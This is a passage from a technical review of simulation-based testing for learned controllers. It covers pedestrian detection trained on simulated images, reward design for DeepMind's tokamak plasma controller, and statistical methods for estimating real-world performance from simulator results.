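| Realistic pictures of random scenes | 0.85 |
| Realistic pictures found by the search | 0.90 |

Simulated failures can therefore improve performance on real images. But longer training alone produced a quarter of the best method's gain, and the REAL experiments lack this comparison. With a different search method, raw simulator images reached 0.87, and making them realistic brought no improvement. The network that produced the realistic images had learned from Cityscapes, so they imitated the look of the test photographs. The gain might be smaller in a city with different streets or cameras.

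Making simulated pedestrians look realistic can also introduce errors. Azer and Flohr (2026) point out in *BodyBridge* that a converted scene can look convincing even when a pedestrian's limbs have moved or their direction has reversed. Their method guides the conversion with each pedestrian's exact pose in CARLA. Compared with an existing method that uses only scene depth, it raised the share of body joints in roughly the right place by 22% for pedestrians within 15 m. They also report that pose accuracy is strongly associated with how well pedestrian detection works.

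The results are less encouraging for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. In *UnrealEvent* (2026), a detector trained only on simulated data scored 0.059 for real pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 2,436 real images raised this to 0.356, but a detector trained from scratch on those images did about as well overall, so the simulated data had contributed almost nothing.

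Simulated images can be more useful when they closely copy the place where the system will operate. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) describes rebuilding recorded drives in a simulator and converting the simulated scenes into realistic images. Adding these images to real ones from elsewhere raised a detector's score in the target area from 39.98 to 51.02. Training only on real images from the target area gave 48.83. The method still requires someone to drive in the target area first, because the simulated scenes are based on recordings made there.

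### Guarding against overfitting to the simulator

The easiest safeguard is to keep some families of scenarios out of the repair. Holding out random images is not enough, because two images of the same child on the same street are nearly the same test. For the braking car, the team could fine-tune on the girl and test on the boy, or hold out a whole map. If collisions disappeared only for the girl, the detector would have learned only her figure. Once the team uses failures from a held-out family to choose its next repair, it needs a new family for the final test.

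A detector that had adapted to CARLA's graphics could still do well on held-out scenarios. Testing it in a second simulator with different graphics and human figures would be a stronger check, provided the team had not also used that simulator for training. Both simulators could still share an error, such as children who always walk upright at a steady speed.

Testing on real images is the most direct check on the detector. The team could collect photographs of children near roads and count how many children the network misses before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, they could also test a third network trained for equally long without the simulated children. This needs no test track, and it would also show whether the original network had trouble with real children. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) measured its network's error on held-out real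 images and held-out CARLA images after every pass through the training data, to detect whether the network improved on one and got worse on the other. The team could monitor fine-tuning in the same way.

Testing a detector on only one collection of real photographs can still overstate how well it will work on other roads. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained only on simulated data. The one trained on a dataset called Synscapes scored 61.6% for detecting people on Cityscapes, but only 31.6% on BDD100K, another collection of real driving images.

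Photographs also cannot show whether the car stops in time. *SidewalkBench* (2026), which tests navigation on pavements, includes a preliminary experiment closer to the full loop. The researchers fine-tuned a navigation network on the two types of pedestrian encounter it handled worst, people crossing and people gesturing, and report improvements in simulation and in the real world. The equivalent for the braking car would be to test the old and new detectors on a track with a child-sized dummy, including at the short distances where the simulated car failed.

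## Training a plasma controller in simulation

The repairs in the previous section began after the simulated car had failed, but engineers can also build requirements into training from the start. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for nuclear fusion experiments, an early example of this approach on a real machine. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network entirely in a simulator, then used it to control a real plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas.

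### The plasma and its simulator

The machine, TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable), is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls. Nineteen coils control the plasma's shape, position and electric current. A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable because any movement up or down accelerates. If control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. Physicists call this a disruption, and on some machines its forces can damage the structure.

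Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape. The DeepMind controller is a single network that receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for that moment, then sets the voltage of every coil, 10,000 times a second.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. On a real tokamak, this trial and error would cause repeated disruptions, so the team used 5,000 copies of a simulator called FGE, running in parallel, usually for one to three days.

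FGE calculates the currents in the coils and chamber walls, and finds the plasma shape at which the magnetic forces balance the pressure. It describes the pressure and current inside the plasma with simple curves that have a few adjustable numbers, rather than modelling how heat and current spread. Even with these simplifications, it is slow. The follow-up paper *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that one copy of FGE took about five hours to simulate one second of plasma during training.

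### How the requirements entered training

| What the team wanted | How it entered training |
|---|---|
| The right plasma shape, position and current | A score from 0 to 1 for each target, combined into the reward |
| Coil currents and other quantities within the machine's limits | The run ends with a large negative reward |
| No use of states that the simulator models badly | Penalties, and conditions that end the run |
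| Good control under uncertain plasma conditions | Different physical parameters in each run |
| A new command every 0.1 milliseconds | A network small enough to run in 0.05 milliseconds |

Each score depends on the error e, the difference between the actual and target values. Tracey and colleagues calculate it as

score = 2 / (1 + 19^((e − good) / (bad − good)))

and cap it at 1. An error equal to "good" scores 1, and one equal to "bad" scores 0.1. For the plasma's shape, the original settings were 0.5 cm and 5 cm, so an error of 2 cm scores 0.55. Any error below 0.5 cm scores 1, which means that training gives no reason to become more precise than that.

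Ending a run at a limit strongly discourages the controller from reaching it, because the controller loses all the rewards it could still have received. But nothing in the finished network enforces the limit; the network has only learned to stay away from the limits of a simulated machine.

Engineers can penalise badly modelled states only if they know where the simulator is wrong. TCV's power supplies, for example, can get stuck at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The simulator modelled the supplies' delays and offsets but not this sticking. The team therefore penalised currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction.

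The controller can change anything the reward leaves out. When the team rewarded only a given position and current, the controller made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution, but it would have been a failure if the experiment had needed a tall plasma and the team had left that out of the reward.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a controller scores 0.95 for shape, 0.95 for current and 0.20 for position. Its average is 0.70, which looks acceptable even though the plasma is far from its target position. A second controller that scored 0.65 on all three would average 0.65, so training on the average would favour the first controller despite its poor position score.

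The minimum, 0.20, exposes the problem but gives the learning program little guidance. As long as position is the worst score, improving the shape or current changes nothing. Degrave and colleagues therefore used combinations between the two, such as the geometric mean or a "smooth maximum". Tracey and colleagues give the latter as

combined score = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(αxᵢ)

where xᵢ are the scores, wᵢ are their weights and α sets how much the worst score counts. Despite the name, a negative α makes it a smoothed minimum.

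| Combination of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, equally weighted | Result |
|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 |
| Smoothed minimum (α = −5) | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 0.20 |

With the smoothed minimum, improving one score can lower the combined score. If one of the good scores rises from 0.95 to 1, the combined score falls from 0.234 to 0.231, because the formula now gives that score less weight. The drop is tiny, but it means a reward can rank two plasmas in the wrong order even when every score in it is sensible.

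A stricter reward can also make learning fail. Tracey and colleagues wanted more accurate control of X-points, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. In a "snowflake" plasma, two of these points lie close together. Training with a strict X-point reward from the start gave an average simulated error of 1.2 cm, compared with 0.67 cm under the original reward. The controller usually failed to form the snowflake, so it received almost no signal about how to improve. Training with the original reward first and then the strict one reduced the error to 0.29 cm.

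### Requirements that must hold at every moment

Even a perfect minimum applies to only one moment at a time. The rewards for a one-second run add up to at most 100, so if the combined score falls from 1 to 0.2 for 10 milliseconds, which is long enough to lose a very tall plasma, the drop reduces the total by less than one point.

Some reward totals show even less about what happened during a run. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to keep the plasma at the right height. The reward at each step is |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|, where Z is the plasma's distance from the target height, so the controller earns reward by moving the plasma closer. When these rewards are added over a whole run, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the starting distance minus the final one. A run in which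 the plasma swings 4 cm away and returns therefore gets the same total as one in which it never moves. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, weakens the cancellation, and the team also ended any run in which the distance reached 5 cm.

Temporal logic offers a way to avoid this. If the shape error must always stay below 2 cm, the satisfaction margin, as used in the pedestrian crossing example, is 2 cm minus the largest error in the run. With that margin as the reward, good moments can't make up for bad ones. But the reward then depends on only one step out of 10,000, which makes learning slow. A smoothed minimum over time would make the reward depend on more steps, but it would again let good moments partly offset bad ones.

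Temporal logic can also express sequences, such as "form two X-points, then bring them together within half a second". A controller trained on such a requirement needs information about which steps it has completed, which the current measurements may not provide. Degrave and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the controller a timetable of targets.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limits out of the reward. It maximises the expected reward subject to

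expected cost ≤ d

where the cost might be the time that a coil spends above its maximum current. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ for as long as the controller breaks the constraint, so engineers do not have to guess how large the penalty should be. But the usual constraint is another average. If d is 1 millisecond per run, 99 clean runs and one with a violation of 100 milliseconds satisfy it.

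Both approaches still define success inside the simulator. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) makes this point about rewards designed so that engineers can prove the controller safe. The proof assumes that the gap between simulation and reality is manageable. That assumption belongs in D, in the notation of the first section.

### Varying what the engineers did not know

Degrave and colleagues could not know the plasma's exact properties before the experiment, so they randomly varied three of them between simulated runs: its electrical resistance, its pressure, and how strongly its current concentrates in the centre. They took the ranges from earlier experiments and did not give the controller the values, so it had to learn commands that worked across all of them. The simulator also added noise to the measurements and offsets to the power supplies.

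Drawing the three numbers at random builds a robustness requirement into the training data, but training still maximises the average reward over the ranges. The team drew each number independently on a logarithmic scale, so all three fall in the top tenth of their ranges on that scale in only one run in 1,000. A controller could do badly in those runs without lowering its average reward much.

Randomisation also cannot produce an effect that is missing from the equations. No choice of delay or offset would have made a simulated power supply get stuck. The pressure setting stayed fixed throughout each run, but real pressure changes when someone switches on the heating. Such omissions are sometimes harmless, and the controller coped with heating on TCV.

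Temperature and pressure mattered more on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of simulating them. In the earlier version, the simulated plasma started at a random temperature but had no extra heating, so it cooled during each run. On the real machine, the controller's errors in shape and position grew as the pressure rose. In the later version, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor and held them constant during each run. The errors no longer grew with pressure in the conditions tested.

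The change in training probably explains much of the improvement, but the later controllers also had different sensors, and their training started from a larger set of recorded plasma states. They still placed the X-point about 4 cm too high or too low in most cases, although the horizontal error was only 0.4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that the vertical error arose because they did not control the current distribution near the plasma's edge during training.

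### What happened on TCV

Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable for the shape to be off by up to 2 cm and the current by up to 5 kiloamperes (kA). The table gives root-mean-square errors, which are averages that give large errors more weight.

| Plasma | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of movements and shapes | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Very tall plasma | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
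| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| D-shaped plasma facing the other way | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| Snowflake | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

The controller also held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds, which nobody had designed a conventional controller to do on TCV.

These results are good evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for this task. They do not prove that the error stayed below 2 cm at every moment, because a brief large error can have little effect on an average. The measurements are also uncertain. Software infers the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors, and its results typically agree with camera images to within about 1 cm.

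The team fitted the simulator's delays, noise and parameter ranges to data from TCV before training, and did not adjust the network afterwards. For the two separate plasmas, they also changed the starting state and the reward, switched off one simulated coil and treated the plasma as having no pressure. The method therefore needed a machine that engineers had already measured well.

### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

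Tracey and colleagues later tried to make the controller more precise. For the simple task of holding the plasma's shape steady, they changed "good" to 0 and "bad" to 2.5 cm, so that even small errors lowered the reward. They tested each controller in one discharge, or plasma experiment.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
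| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The updated software improved results both in simulation and on TCV. The stricter reward then halved the error in simulation, but the error on TCV rose by 24%. The plasma's resistance in that discharge was near the edge of the range used in training, and the team suggests that the stricter controller performed less well under this condition. Each controller was tested in only one discharge, so ordinary variation between discharges could also explain the difference.

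In a snowflake test on TCV, the average X-point error fell from 3.66 cm in an earlier discharge to 1.74 cm, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the learned controller took over. The average covers only the time before control was lost, so it improved even though the run failed. Anyone comparing controllers would need to report disruptions separately or count the rest of the planned run as failed.

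### From TCV towards larger machines

By 2026, learned controllers were running on other tokamaks, though usually for a small part of each experiment. The Chinese company ENN's EXL-50U tokamak needs better control. In a series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption, and about three-quarters of these disruptions occurred because the plasma escaped vertically.

Xing and colleagues built their simulator from recordings of real discharges. To match two of those discharges, they had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 and 2.3 and add noise. Without these corrections, one simulated plasma swung widely or escaped, while the real plasma only oscillated.

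Xing and colleagues' controller then took over in more than ten real discharges and kept the plasma stable during the periods they assessed. In seven of these, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, similar to that of the conventional controller, and it used less voltage. The comparison is slightly uneven because the conventional controller ran for 100 milliseconds and the learned one for the next 100. Ten takeovers without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In one discharge, control became visibly worse when the plasma current began to fall, which the researchers describe as a mismatch between the model and the machine.

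For a reactor the size of ITER, the evidence still comes from simulation. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) train a controller to regulate the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor. The safety factor describes how the magnetic field winds around the doughnut-shaped plasma and helps engineers judge whether the plasma is stable. The controller brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 tests.

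In most of the failures, the stored energy was acceptable but the safety factor was not. The reward is the product of a score for each. The energy score falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 megajoules (MJ), and the safety-factor score falls to 0.1 at an error of 2.0. For example, with targets of 400 MJ and 3.0, a 5% error lowers the energy score to 0.85 but the safety-factor score only to 0.89. When the heating and current reached their limits and the controller could not meet both targets, it tracked the safety factor less accurately, because the scales of 200 MJ and 2.0 had in effect given stored energy priority.

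Choi and colleagues also replaced the model of how heat moves through the plasma and changed several other settings, without retraining the controller. The combined error was 3.2% in the original simulator, 4.3% in one altered version and 5.3% in another, though the targets differed. These changes are a harder test than varying a few parameters, but all three versions leave out the delays of the real equipment.

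In another test, Choi and colleagues added 50 MJ to the energy measurement while the target was 270 MJ. The controller brought the measured value back to 273 MJ, which they take as evidence that it responds to feedback. But the true energy was 223 MJ, 17% below the target, and no reward based on measurements would reveal this error. A conventional feedback controller would probably make the same mistake, so with either controller, meeting the requirement depends on the sensor being accurate.

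In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC to produce more energy from fusion than it takes to heat the plasma. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), the two companies planned to optimise SPARC in simulation before it was fully running and to test how DeepMind's software could help operate it. Shankland still described that energy gain as a future goal in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, published at the end of August 2026.

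### What stayed outside the learned controller

On TCV, a conventional controller created the plasma and held it steady before the network took over. Degrave and colleagues warn that their training does not guarantee that the network will avoid disruptions. For a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown.

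The DIII-D experiments kept more of the machine's usual control system. The learned controller took over partway through a discharge, and a separate loop that corrects the plasma's height 20,000 times a second could stay on. When it did, its commands were added to the network's, so a good result was evidence for the two together. In one discharge, the team switched off the fast loop and saw no loss of control quality, which is better evidence for the network alone.

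EXL-50U's normal control system took over again at the end of each test period. In the discharge where control had been getting worse, the plasma moved a long way after this handover. Xing and colleagues exclude that movement from their results because the learned controller was no longer active. But the plasma may already have been hard to bring back under control when the learned controller handed it over, so a requirement for the whole discharge should also cover the plasma's state at handover.

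Mao and colleagues propose a more systematic way to divide the work, and tested it on a four-legged robot. A learned controller acts freely within an inner region of the safe states. When the robot reaches the edge of that region, a controller based on a physical model takes over and brings it back. The learned controller also trains on these recoveries. The space between the inner region and the true safety limit allows for delays in computing and acting.

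A backup controller would have little time to take over a plasma. At the 1.4 kHz growth rate of TCV's tallest plasma, an uncorrected displacement would grow from 70% to 100% of a safety limit in about a quarter of a millisecond, or two to three control steps. The backup would have to take over much earlier or run much faster, and its physical model would have to be accurate in the same states that the learned controller was trained to avoid.

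## Estimating real performance from simulator results

Tracey and colleagues could simulate their plasma controllers as often as they liked, but they had only one real discharge for each. Many teams similarly have plenty of simulated results, which may be wrong, and too few real ones for a precise estimate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip company NVIDIA, combines the two to estimate a system's average real-world performance.

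### Correcting a real average

Suppose a team drives a car through 100 real junctions and finds that the car's distance to the nearest other vehicle averages 10.0 m. In simulations of the same 100 scenarios, the average is 9.0 m. In another 1,000 simulated scenarios from the same kind of traffic, it is 8.5 m. The 100 real scenarios were therefore probably a little easier than usual, and the team should lower its estimate of the real average to about 9.5 m.

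The simulated distances in this example are 1 m too short, but both simulated averages contain the same error, so it cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other.

Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. The estimate is

estimate = F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′)

where F̄ is the average real result in n paired scenarios, Ḡ is the average simulated result in the same scenarios, and Ḡ′ is the average in k other scenarios that the team only simulated. The number β sets how much of the difference to apply. For a fixed β, the variance of the estimate is

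(1/n) Var(F) − (2β/n) Cov(F, G) + β² (1/n + 1/k) Var(G)

where the covariance, Cov(F, G), is positive if scenarios with high simulated results also tend to have high real ones. This is smallest when β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), and substituting that value gives

Var(estimate) = (1/n) (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) Var(F).

Var(F) measures how much real results vary from one scenario to the next. The correlation ρ is 1 if the real results are an exact, increasing linear function of the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n, so the expression in brackets is the share of that variance that remains when simulation is used.

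### How much the simulations are worth

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives through intersections, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Each simulated episode replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the car drive itself for eight. They had 138 paired episodes and 781 that were only simulated, and the correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. The table shows how many real episodes would give the same precision without simulation, according to the variance formula.

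| Correlation | 138 pairs and 781 simulated episodes | 138 pairs and unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 139 | 139 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 152 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 184 |
| 0.7 | 236 | 271 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
| 0.995 | 870 | About 13,800 |
| 1 | 919 | No limit |

Luo and colleagues report 807 real episodes instead of 870 because they used the variances they measured, which were 1.0374 without simulation and 0.1776 with it. Distances varying about 10% more in the 781 extra episodes than in the paired ones would explain the gap between 807 and 870. By either figure, the 138 real episodes combined with simulation gave an estimate about as precise as six times as many real episodes would give alone.

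At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation would add the equivalent of only 46 real episodes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for a closely related method, in which a correlation of ρ reduces the number of real results needed by about ρ² × 100%, or 25% here.

In a test with a four-legged robot, simulator results that correlated weakly with real ones barely improved the estimate of real performance. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 trials run both in reality and in simulation, and in 400 run only in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation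 to 0.62, and they conclude that achieving the same precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests.

That conclusion leaves out the pairs used to train the network. By their formula, 145 pairs would match 200 real tests, but training takes another 50, for a total of 195. The measured variance fell by about 6%, which is equivalent to running 12 or 13 extra real tests. Training the network on existing data from related situations would avoid the need for the 50 additional pairs, and Luo and colleagues did this successfully in another experiment.

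The correlation of 0.995 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it measures agreement across all episodes, and a busy intersection will have closer vehicles than an empty one in almost any simulator that copies the scene. The reported variance implies that distances had a standard deviation of about 12, presumably in metres. Even with this correlation, the best linear prediction from the simulated distance would typically be wrong by about 1.2 m. An error of that size hardly affects an average, but it could easily change whether a car hits a pedestrian. The appendix also describes the distance as measured at 10 seconds, the end of the episode, so a near miss halfway through might not count.

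### What the estimate assumes

The paired and simulated-only scenarios must both come from the distribution the car will meet in use. Teams often break this assumption by collecting more of the situations they find interesting or dangerous. If the extra simulations contained heavier traffic than the pairs, the shorter distances in those simulations would make the real drives look unusually easy, and the correction would lower the estimate too much.

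The real results must also come from the version of the car being assessed. The simulator results can come from an older version, as long as the team uses that same version for both the pairs and the extra scenarios. Finally, the team must be able to recreate each real scenario in the simulator to form the pairs.

### When the real runs contain no collisions

Luo and colleagues estimate averages, and say that safety also requires attention to rare, severe outcomes. The method can estimate a collision rate, which is the average when each episode scores 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, but it can fail badly when collisions are rare.

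If the true rate is one collision in 1,000 episodes, there is an 87% chance that 138 real episodes will contain none. Suppose the simulator also produces no collisions in those 138 scenarios, but eight in the other 781. Since every real result is 0, the estimated covariance is 0, and so is β. The method then gives a collision rate of zero with an estimated variance of zero, and the eight simulated collisions have no effect. But by the 3/n rule, 138 real episodes without a collision are compatible with a rate of up to 2.2%.

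Setting β to 1 would not solve the problem, because the estimate would then be the simulator's own collision rate: 8/781, or 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 1.7%. All eight collisions might be false alarms, and the simulator might have missed real ones. The team can conclude from the 138 pairs only that the two verdicts probably disagree in less than 2.2% of episodes, and that bound is higher than the rate the team wants to estimate.

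A single real collision would not help much, because the estimated correlation would depend on that one episode. The estimate would be 1 if the simulator reproduced the collision and produced no others in the paired scenarios, but close to 0 if the only simulated collision happened in a different paired scenario.

The team could count near misses, which are more common than collisions. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues estimated how often the time to collision fell below one second. To save computation, they used simulations in which other road users followed fixed paths to predict the results of simulations in which those road users reacted. At intersections, the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.43. Even with a precise near-miss rate, the team would have to know how many near misses turn into collisions.

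### Robot arms in imperfect simulators

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, prediction-powered inference. It combines many predictions, in this case simulated trials, with a few true results, which are used to estimate the predictions' error. The simplest version sets β to 1. It averages the simulated scores and adds the average difference (real minus simulated) across the pairs.

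In one experiment, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items. Each trial scored 0 if the arm grasped nothing and 1 if it completed the task, with partial scores in between. One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the aim was to estimate how well it would handle about 120 other objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated results and 700 simulated results, the correlation was 0.72 and the confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get the same interval from real trials alone.

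The correlation can depend heavily on which scenarios are in the test. For a second controller, adapted from a large pretrained model called π0, it was 0.59 across four starting positions, and simulation saved just over 20% of the real trials. Without the fourth position, which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials. The simulator had predicted the large difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. The 0.995 correlation at intersections might also fall if the team looked only at busy ones.

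Badithela and colleagues also tried to raise the correlation by using the same random seed in both settings and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

Badithela and colleagues object mainly to Sim2Val's confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Sim2Val estimates its variance from pairs of real and simulated results, and with few pairs that estimate can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. Their own intervals are valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits. After 138 real episodes without a collision, such an interval would still have to allow for a collision rate of around 2%, however many simulations the team added.

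The comparison of methods used one simulator setting in place of reality and another as the simulation. Sim2Val's intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as the number of simulations grew. This evidence is only suggestive, because the "true" value was estimated from 400 runs and was itself uncertain.

The stronger guarantee still assumes that all scenarios come from the same distribution. In the robot experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a digital library, not the collection of real toys. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, such as plates, but that does not make the two collections equivalent.

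### Doing without pairs

Engineers cannot always pair a real test with an exactly matching simulation, for example when a robot's operators do not know precisely where each block is. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the real result from information such as a photograph of the starting scene. The training data can include simulations, earlier versions of the system and tests in other countries. *X4Val* then corrects the predictions using a few real results from the intended setting, much as Sim2Val does.

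One experiment used 200 evaluations of a new driving system and 1,000 of each of five earlier versions. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, making it about as precise as an estimate from 325 evaluations without the method. However, this experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving. In another experiment, using data from the United States reduced the variance of estimates for Germany by 15–20%.

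The network must not be trained on the same real results that are used to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this overlap makes the prediction errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. Luo and colleagues split the data into groups and correct each group with a network trained on the others. They leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which cases to measure, reports that its intervals for rare events contained the true value far less often than they should have.

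These methods all work better the more closely the simulator matches reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) suggests using a set of deliberately varied simulators instead. Before each real test, the simulators predict whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and tests with more confident predictions get more weight in the average. This weighted average is more accurate than an ordinary one only if it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces.

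### Letting the simulator choose the real tests

When failures are rare, a simulator may be more useful for choosing which real tests to run than for correcting the average of their results. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling that uses a fast model to choose where to test and an accurate one to determine what counts as a failure. If track tests replace the accurate model, simulator errors can waste tests but cannot cause a real pass to be counted as a failure.

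Suppose that 2% of scenarios look dangerous in simulation, and the team draws half of its 138 track tests from them. As in the earlier example of importance sampling, each failure in these 69 tests gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each failure in the other 69 gets a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If seven of the dangerous-looking tests fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 7 × 0.04/138, or 0.2%. At that rate, 138 ordinary tests would probably have found no failures.

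But a single failure among the tests that looked safe would raise the estimate from 0.2% to 1.6%. Even 69 passes out of 69 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.3% in those scenarios, which make up 98% of driving. The method is therefore good at measuring failures that the simulator can predict, but ruling out false confidence would take many more real tests.

Uneven weights also make a small set of tests less informative about overall performance. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports 50 weighted trials on a real robot. Their effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, was only 12.4. The paper's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the learned model that helped choose the trials.

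A team can estimate the failure rate entirely in simulation, but the estimate applies only to the simulator. *From Research to Practice* describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, the team might find the 10% of runs in which the car comes closest to a pedestrian, generate similar runs, find the closest 10% of those, and so on. If the fourth threshold is a collision, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees for a limited number of samples, but these do not cover the reality gap either.

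All these estimates depend on how likely each condition is in real use. Warner and colleagues used a distribution of position errors meant to represent the largest that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the errors of the truck's sensors. A sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring every sensor, but a distribution of position errors might not include delays. The model car in the earlier section failed because obstacles appeared late in its sensor data.

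### Simulators that learn from data

The simulator in the intersection experiment was itself partly learned. It used neural reconstruction, which fits a three-dimensional scene to a recorded drive and can show it from a slightly different position. Engineers can check at least some of the simulator's images against the recording.

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, often as video, from the current scene and the car's action. It can generate situations that nobody recorded, but those predictions can't be compared with a recording. It also learns mostly from ordinary driving. If human drivers in the training data almost never accelerated towards a pedestrian, the model has little basis for predicting what happens when a faulty driving system does.

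Experiments with robots suggest that world models tend to be too optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the models tested made tasks look easier than they were on real robots, although there were only five real trials for each combination of task and controller. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. The line fitted to their predictions was

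predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087.

A controller that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that always succeeded would be judged correctly. Extra training reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The "true" rates came from a conventional simulator, so these errors do not include the gap between that simulator and reality.

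Pairing simulated runs with real results could correct this overestimate on average, but it could not show whether a particular run that succeeded in simulation would also succeed in reality. The error is largest for the controllers that fail most.

### Checking a world model before using its verdicts

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for world models used in testing. A model must meet each level's requirements before moving up to the next.

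| Level | What its developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stable |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures |
| L2: envelope-declared | The model's reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and it rejects inputs outside them |
| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the world model or the system under test |
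| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality |

Only at L4 would a verdict count as evidence of safety. The first two levels support no claim about whether verdicts are correct.

The researchers applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 scenes with a commanded manoeuvre and used a separate network to work out which manoeuvre the video it generated showed. On real video, that network's estimate of the car's path was off by 0.77 m on average.

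| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video in appearance and motion (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Video shows the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time for which the average error stays within 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better. Someone who chose a simulator by how realistic its video looked would therefore have picked the worse one for testing a driving system. The difference in realism was small on one measure and larger on another that gives more weight to motion. Vista's videos also came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated Epona's themselves.

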